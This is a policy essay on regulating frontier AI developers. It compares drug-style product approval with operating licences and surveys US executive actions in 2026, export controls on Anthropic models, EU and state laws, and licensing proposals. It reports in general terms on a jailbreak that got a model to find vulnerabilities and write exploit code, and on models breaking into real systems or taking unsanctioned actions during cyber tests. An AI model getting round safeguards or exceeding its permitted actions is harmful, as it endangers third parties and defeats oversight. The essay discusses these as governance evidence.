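Opponents of approval also argue that it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was considering whether to require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon played down the idea. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in response to Hassett's remarks, opens with the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three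 years after Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

A slow review would be even harder to justify for AI. According to the essay, drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A review as long as the FDA's would leave some models out of date before release. A delay could also affect many fields at once, since the same model might help doctors, programmers and people defending computer networks.

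The size of the loss depends largely on the length of the review. A 30-day review takes up 7% to 10% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. Unlike patients with an untreatable disease, who have no earlier treatment to use, customers can usually keep using the previous model while they wait. They therefore miss only the new model's improvement over the old one, though that could still be a large loss if the improvement is a major advance in medicine or security. Defenders could have early access during the review, which the essay supports.

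Suppose a review causes a month's delay that costs the public $500 million, but might prevent an accident costing $50 billion. The review is worth it if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point (500 million ÷ 50 billion). If the accident would cost $5 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so two people could agree on the cost of delay and still reach opposite conclusions about the review. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against letting an imagined catastrophe automatically justify the strictest rule, because almost any delay seems acceptable compared with the end of the world.

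The essay also raises a constitutional objection. Models produce text, and US courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can speak. A company licence might face the same problem if the company needed it before offering any model to the public.

Product approval favours companies that can afford lawyers and survive a long wait. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. An operating licence would move most of the waiting to the start. A newcomer would have to get its licence first, but an established developer could make routine changes without waiting for approval. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, most newcomers would not need a licence until they were already large.

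## Which of the two do today's frontier AI rules follow?

Neither the European Union nor the US states with frontier AI laws require developers to have an operating licence or to get each model approved before release. Their laws mostly require developers to manage their models' risks and report how they do it. The US federal government has no comparable law, but for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 it decided who could use particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By the autumn it was collecting promises about how the companies run themselves.

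### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models early, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

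Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a more formal process. The White House order describes three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
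3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the review could end well before the public gets the model. The threshold also depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

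Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. The order also has no test for when a changed model counts as a new one, so a developer could not tell from it whether to resubmit a model after further training.

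### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safety filters. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

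Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence from the department. In his letter, he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered users in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, and it switched off both models for everyone that day.

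Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

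Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

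Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The comparison with other models is good evidence that these particular answers added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else a determined attacker might have obtained from Fable 5. The government may have had secret information about that.

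Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence supported the restriction. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains 12 questions, including which technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The members understood that Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

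They also asked whether the government had first given Anthropic the chance to act voluntarily. Politico reported that the government had asked the company to take Fable 5 off the market and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### The terms of their return

Lutnick first allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, on 26 June, to organisations on an approved list, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In his letter, which Axios saw, he cited "significant progress" and kept the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use it again the next day.

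Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter that recognises the method in Amazon's report and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. As far as Anthropic's published account shows, it had not retrained the underlying model for this. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The new filter stops the method in more than 99% of cases, but an attacker can try again. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic expects the answers that do get through to be too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. The figure covers a single known method and is weak evidence about methods that nobody has found yet.

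Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing for joint research, and help develop a common standard for the industry. These promises resemble the duties that drug companies take on with an approval, except that no statute requires them.

In practice, the government judged a combination of weights, filters and customers, any of which could change the following week. Mythos 5 had weaker filters than Fable 5, yet it returned four days earlier because the government knew who would be using it. A permission based only on the weights would have treated the two products alike.

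The new filter blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one, and users complained. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic said it would spend the coming weeks improving the filter's ability to distinguish misuse from legitimate work. A looser filter might also let Amazon's method through again. Anthropic has promised to let the government test new safeguards that it builds in response to serious jailbreaks, but it is unclear from its published commitments whether it must do the same when it relaxes an old one.

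As a longer-term answer, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to judge jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score close to zero on added ability. An agreed scale could have given both sides a basis for their argument in June, but the government would still have had to decide what score justified withdrawing a product.

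### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a limited preview for a small group whose names the company had shared with the government.

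There were about 20 of these customers when the preview began on 26 June. OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process "the long-term default". It said GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, did not reach OpenAI's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, but acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create risks the company had not foreseen.

Over the next two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the company launched the models publicly on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from government leaders. No published criteria explain why GPT-5.6 was ready for the public on 9 July but not on 26 June.

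Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it later that month, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Much less is known about how the government handled releases after July, when a written framework was due to replace these informal talks.

### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

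The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that information could be unclassified without the administration wanting to "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In October the text was still secret, so it was unclear even which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

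Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes models with published weights, although some are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

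Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Because models keep changing, evidence about a nearly finished version is more likely to apply to the one customers get, but it comes late, when a serious flaw is more expensive to fix.

Employees would also have limited access to the model during the review, with logs of everyone who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the rule would restrict internal deployment, the developer's own use of its model. It would also help keep the tested version unchanged for up to 30 days. But the engineers might then have trouble fixing any problems the reviewers found. Once the model was on sale, the developer could go back to changing it every week.

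None of these accounts mentions a rule for updates, so they don't show whether a developer that retrains a reviewed model, or connects it to new tools, must submit it again, only tell the government, or do neither. Drug and aviation regulators publish their rules for product changes before anyone applies.

### Is this licensing by another name?

Critics on the left and right say the White House's framework for frontier AI is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues that the White House now controls which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Its paper, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objects mainly that Congress never authorised the system and that outsiders cannot check it. An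 administration could, for example, secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a release by a company it disliked. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy.

The administration says the framework is voluntary, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rather than ordering it to. The export controls were mandatory, but they rested on a 2018 statute, not on the executive order. The order's disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged. The controls therefore did not breach the order, although they came only ten days after it and affected Anthropic much as a withdrawn approval would have.

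Lutnick's wording makes the official position harder to defend. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The critics are right about June. Anthropic could not legally supply two named products to much of the world until an official was satisfied with them, which amounts to product approval even though it began after release. The case of GPT-5.6 is less certain. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and we don't know what the government would have done if it had. The evidence since August is too thin to say whether companies treat the review as optional.

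This process lacked most of what makes an approval informative. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers agree with the regulator beforehand on what their product must achieve, but Anthropic learned what would satisfy the government only during the negotiations. Other developers could learn little from the result. One that wanted to avoid the same treatment would not know whether to improve its filters, vet its customers or maintain better relations with the White House.

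### Promises about how companies run themselves

In September, attention moved from individual models to the companies. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the 29th. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.) Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, was not among them. The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

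- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They should also stop models from breaking into outside systems by accident, as several had during tests that summer.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

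Banks divide up risk management in much the same way. The controls apply for as long as a company trains and runs models, so the company could put a new line of instructions through the same checks as new weights. Under the accord, each company decides whether to do so.

The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

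| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce its plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

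The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. Since the standards are internal, an auditor might correctly report that a company had met them even if they were very low. An airline's safety management system also relies on the company's own procedures, but the FAA checks them against a published rule before it lets the airline carry passengers.

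The accord is not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Amodei called it "a start", and the text mentions that laws might follow. An auditor whose warnings were ignored could complain to the board, but the accord gives no public authority the power to step in.

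### The European Union's two documents

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on frontier developers but does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

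Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta rejected. The Code's safety chapter requires two main documents: a framework describing how the company assesses risks and decides which to accept, and a report on each model. The report contains test results and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, much like a safety case. The framework is evidence about an organisation and the report is evidence about a product, so the EU asks AI developers for both kinds of evidence, which airlines and aircraft manufacturers supply separately. The developer sends both documents to the Commission's AI Office but doesn't have to wait for its approval.

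The Code also covers updates. A developer must revise its report if it has reason to think that a change has seriously weakened its argument for safety. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing per answer. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

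A developer that shortens its model's replies could probably release the change at once, since shorter replies are unlikely to affect the argument that the model won't help with a cyberattack. Giving the model control of users' email accounts might well affect that argument, and if it did, the developer would have to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. This division is sensible, but the developer itself decides which changes need a new assessment.

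The Commission's 2025 guidelines also explain when a changed model counts as a new one. If the original developer retrains its model, the result counts as the same model, so the five major updates to GPT-4o would all have counted as the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25.

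Very few customers will use that much computing power to modify a model. The rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it hostile, and would have used only a tiny fraction of the threshold.

If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce its risks, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. The Commission can therefore withdraw a model much as a product regulator can, though it never approved the model.

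### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws share much of this design. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the EU Code and six state bills, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, publication of at least part of it, an assessment of each model's risks, and steps to reduce those risks. Bills with stricter requirements have mostly failed. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

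California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both identify frontier models by the amount of computing used and place the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model trained with over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Similar to California |
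| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Change | New assessment if a change undermines the safety argument | New public report for a "substantially modified" model | Similar to California |
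| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible recall | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, a developer chooses its own safety standards, but it breaks the law if it ignores them. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and it can do so on the day of release. The statute does not define "substantially modified". Major retraining would presumably count, but a new tool or a looser filter might not, because neither changes the model itself. The developer must also review its safety framework every year and explain any material change to it within 30 days.

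Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The requirement covers even models that a company never releases. California, like the EU, therefore regulates some of a developer's conduct between releases.

Illinois's S.B. 315 requires developers to hire independent evaluators, according to CSIS. Lawmakers in California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it before the final text, so companies there need only disclose whether they used an evaluator. Those two states therefore rely largely on what companies report about themselves. Illinois will also have an outside evaluator's opinion, though the evaluator cannot stop a release.

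All three statutes focus on disasters. CSIS found that the state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither ChatGPT's sycophancy nor Grok's praise of Hitler came near those figures, so they probably would not have counted as incidents under these laws. The EU's definition of serious harm is broader and includes violations of fundamental rights.

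The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. California's fines are unlikely to change a large company's decision about a profitable release, although a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might worry its customers and investors.

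Supporters of the state laws see their light touch as an advantage. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to disclose adapts easily because companies can revise their frameworks as they learn. But it may also leave a regulator with an accurate description of a dangerous practice and no power to stop it.

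### Approval, licence or disclosure

The table sorts these rules by what they do, whatever their supporters and critics call them.

| Rule | Closest match | Main difference from the pure case |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Product approval | No criteria set beforehand, and imposed after release |
| Review under the executive order | Voluntary product testing | Nobody has to take part |
| White House accord | The duties of an operating licence | No licence to lose |
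| EU Act and Code | Continuing duties for both model and company | No permission needed before release |
| California and New York | Disclosure | Developers must also follow their published frameworks |
| Illinois | Disclosure with an outside check | The evaluator cannot block a release |

The EU comes closest to combining the two systems, because it collects evidence about both the company and the model and can take a dangerous model off the market. If a developer repeatedly ignored its own framework but none of its current models had yet caused harm, the Commission could fine it and restrict its models in Europe, and California could fine it. An aviation regulator could ground an airline that behaved like this, but neither the Commission nor California could suspend the developer's permission to train its next model, because developers don't need permission to train models.

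## What would an operating licence for a frontier AI developer require?

Three proposals from 2026 would give an outside body in the United States continuing authority over frontier developers. Together they contain most of the parts of an operating licence, though none is a pure example of one.

### Federal standards and standing examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed of the three. It would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer would have to publish a safety framework, as California already requires, and name an officer responsible for it. The framework would have to address five risks: weapons such as pathogens and nuclear devices, cyberattacks, the automation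 of AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer would state how it tests for the risk, which result would require it to act, and when it would tell the government.

In California, the company chooses its own safety standards. Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set the minimum, and no revision could reduce protection for the public. Government examiners would then check that the developer follows its framework (compliance) and that the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). ARI would eventually let accredited private firms do much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy. The adequacy check is meant to stop a company from passing an audit against its own low standards, as it could under the White House accord.

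ARI bases its proposed examiners on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks year-round. Other government staff would test the AI models. ARI wants both because tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company hasn't responded, and an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

Developers would also file confidential reports on how much of their research is done by AI. The reports would be due every quarter, and within four business days of any material change. They would state the share of computing that goes to AI systems working autonomously, and the share of those systems' output that a person has examined. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up progress so much that the standards fall behind between revisions.

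In an emergency, a few senior officials could order a developer to stop training a model, using it internally or offering it to customers. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under a rule like ARI's, the Commerce Department would have had to go to a judge within three days to keep its export controls on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days.

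ARI's plan lacks the central feature of an operating licence, because a developer would not need permission to start work. A company that kept breaking the rules would face penalties and perhaps emergency orders, but the regulator would have no licence to suspend. Congress could change this by forbidding unlicensed training above the threshold and letting the regulator suspend licences.

### A Wall Street model for AI

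The 30-day review that Demis Hassabis proposed in July was part of a larger plan he modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The Council on Foreign Relations describes FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Frontier developers would fund a similar standards body. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*. It would also work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market,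 Hassabis wrote in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

The comparison with FINRA is loose, because FINRA's work is much closer to operator licensing than to product approval. An American brokerage firm generally has to join FINRA before it can deal with the public. FINRA then examines how the firm treats its customers and keeps its records, and can fine or expel it, but it does not decide whether a particular share is a good investment.

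Hassabis's proposed body would be funded and federally overseen like FINRA, but its main power would be over products rather than companies. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would be "encouraged" to publish system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and test results), follow strong cybersecurity practices and pay for safety research. A body closer to FINRA would have compulsory membership and could expel a developer with poor security, even if all its models had passed their tests.

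### Limits on pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His later plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would regulate more of how companies work. The legislation it outlines has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

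That wait would apply to internal deployment, which a rule about releases would not cover. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had waited. This is one reason Amodei wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said they should check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. As a precedent, he cited supervisors who work inside banks.

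Anthropic had already drafted a bill, which leaked. The campaigner Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The essay came later and may go further than the draft. But the dispute shows that a power to block a model may be of little use if the government must first produce evidence it is unlikely to have.

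| | ARI | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged about the company | Whether its framework meets federal standards, and whether it follows the framework | Security, openness and research funding, at first only as encouraged practice | Whether it keeps its safety commitments and limits its pace |
| Judged about each model | Government tests against federal standards and the developer's own thresholds | Tests for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities before release | The developer's risk assessment and outside tests |
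| Who can stop a release | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Only the developer at first, later the standards body | The government |

### The evidence an examiner would sample

No examiner could read everything a frontier developer records, so a licence would depend on sampling. A small random sample would reliably expose a careless company. If 5% of a company's change records are wrong and examiners pick 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

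A random sample of transcripts would almost never expose a rare disaster. After finding that Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew about. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 100,000 would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. For rare events, examiners have to test how well the company searches. For example, they could plant realistic fake incidents in its records and see how many it finds.

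A licence would need at least six kinds of evidence:

1. **A safety case with stated conditions.** It would cover the developer's whole service and state what must remain true for its argument to hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has some of this structure. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists the argument's limitations. An examiner would pick a few claims and trace each one back to the raw results.
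2. **Change records.** Examiners would check some entries in the company's register against the tests behind them. They would also choose random hours from the past quarter, find out exactly which weights, instructions, filters and tools customers were using, and look for every difference in the register. Starting from the live service catches changes that nobody recorded.
3. **Internal-deployment records.** These list which models the staff and their AI agents use, since when, and with what permissions. An examiner could compare the list with the computing logs, because a model that runs on thousands of chips leaves traces there. To check ARI's figures on human review, the examiner might take 100 pieces of AI-written code marked as reviewed and see how long each reviewer had the file open.
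4. **Incident and near-miss reports.** Examiners would collect incidents that outsiders had noticed and check whether the developer had recorded them too. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).
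5. **Staff and security audits.** An examiner could choose 30 people who recently left the company and check when each lost access to the model weights. Others could interview safety staff without their managers, or hire specialists to try to steal a harmless file stored alongside the weights.
6. **Proof that the company fixed earlier findings.** The examiner would take findings that the company had marked as closed and repeat the test that first exposed each problem. If the finding was that a test environment could reach the internet, the examiner would try to reach the internet from it.

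Outside evaluators would also need security audits, because they hold the same secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data (METR, 2026). METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

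Anthropic's search for incidents also shows why outsiders should choose some of the sample. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found the fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Staff came across that set only because they were gathering transcripts to share with METR.

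Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for much auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find. Her objection applies most strongly to ARI's test of adequacy. An examiner can already check whether a filter blocks 99% of a set of dangerous requests, as the company said it would, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how rarely a model must deceive its developer for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Early examinations would therefore reveal more about a company's honesty and discipline than about the danger from its models.

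### A hypothetical month of changes

A licence also needs rules for change control. The following example is invented. A developer called Tern sells a model, T3, and has a stronger one, T4, that only its staff can use. Its licence depends on a safety case with four conditions:

- A: T3's filters block at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests that the regulator keeps secret and regularly renews.
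- B: T3 asks the user before it does anything irreversible in at least 99% of test tasks.
- C: T3 has only the tools and reasoning settings that the safety case covers.
- D: A person reviews every change that an AI system makes to Tern's training code.

Tern asks whether each change could make any condition false. If the engineers can explain in writing why it could not, they log the change and release it. Otherwise, Tern runs a test it agreed with the regulator beforehand, much as the maker of a medical device does under a predetermined change control plan. If the service passes, Tern notifies the regulator and releases the change. Tern has to wait for permission if the service fails, if the two sides have not agreed on a test, or if the change goes beyond what the safety case covers.

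| Day | Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redesign the payment page | Log only | The page has no connection to the model |
| 3 | Add computers identical to the existing ones | Log only | Same chips and software, and an automatic check finds matching answers |
| 5 | Give free users a reasoning setting that only paying users had | Log only | The safety case already covers every setting for all users |
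| 8 | Run T3 on a new type of chip | Notify | A and B could fail, but T3 passes both tests on the new chip |
| 11 | Loosen the filter for programming requests | Notify | The filters still block 99.3% of the secret set |
| 14 | Train T3 further on customer-service conversations | Notify | T3 passes every agreed test, including on unrelated subjects |
| 17 | Limit T3 to 25 words between actions | Wait | T3 fails the test for B |
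| 20 | Connect T3 to users' email accounts | Wait | C does not include this tool |
| 24 | Block a newly discovered jailbreak | Notify | The change only tightens a filter, so Tern releases it at once and reports it within a day |
| 27 | Let T4 edit training code, with a person reviewing one edit in ten | Wait | The change would break D |

The word limit moved up two classes. Tern's engineers first classed it as "log only" because they expected it to affect only style. But Tern runs its standard tests on every change to the instructions, whatever its class. The tests showed that T3 now asked before irreversible actions in only 97% of tasks, because it left out the question to save words. Tern could then ask for permission or, more sensibly, abandon the limit. Anthropic made a similar mistake in April 2026, when a 25-word limit passed several weeks of testing before a wider set of tests revealed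 a loss of ability.

The change on day 27 would not affect any customer, and a law that applied only from release would not cover it. Amodei's speed limits and ARI's quarterly reports seem aimed most at this kind of change, because a stronger model would be helping to build its successor with less human review.

If every month looked like this and each review took 30 days, about three changes would be waiting for permission at any time, compared with ten if every change needed permission. The shorter queue depends on Tern classifying its changes honestly. Tern would make only about nine "log only" entries a quarter, so examiners could check them all. If they found several in the wrong class, the regulator could require notice of every change of that kind for the next year.

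The fixed floors in A and B also prevent a slow decline over many updates. Where a condition has no fixed number, Tern should compare each new version with the one the regulator last examined.

### Going back to an earlier version

Suppose that on day 28 Tern finds that T3 has been flattering users since its extra training on day 14. The company should be able to undo the change immediately, but an older version can have dangers of its own. A licence could allow Tern to revert without permission if it meets four conditions:

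- The earlier version ran lawfully under the licence within the past 90 days.
- Nobody has since discovered a serious fault in it.
- Tern restores all its parts together, or tests any new combination of old and new parts.
- Tern tells the regulator within a day.

The complete version from day 13 fails the second condition, because it would let through the jailbreak that Tern blocked on day 24. Tern can instead restore the old weights and keep the new filter. This combination has never run before, so it has to pass the tests for A and B first, which might take a few hours. xAI's accidental return to Grok's old instructions in July 2025 shows the risk of skipping this step.

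### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have already tried some of this work. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR has since examined Anthropic in more depth.

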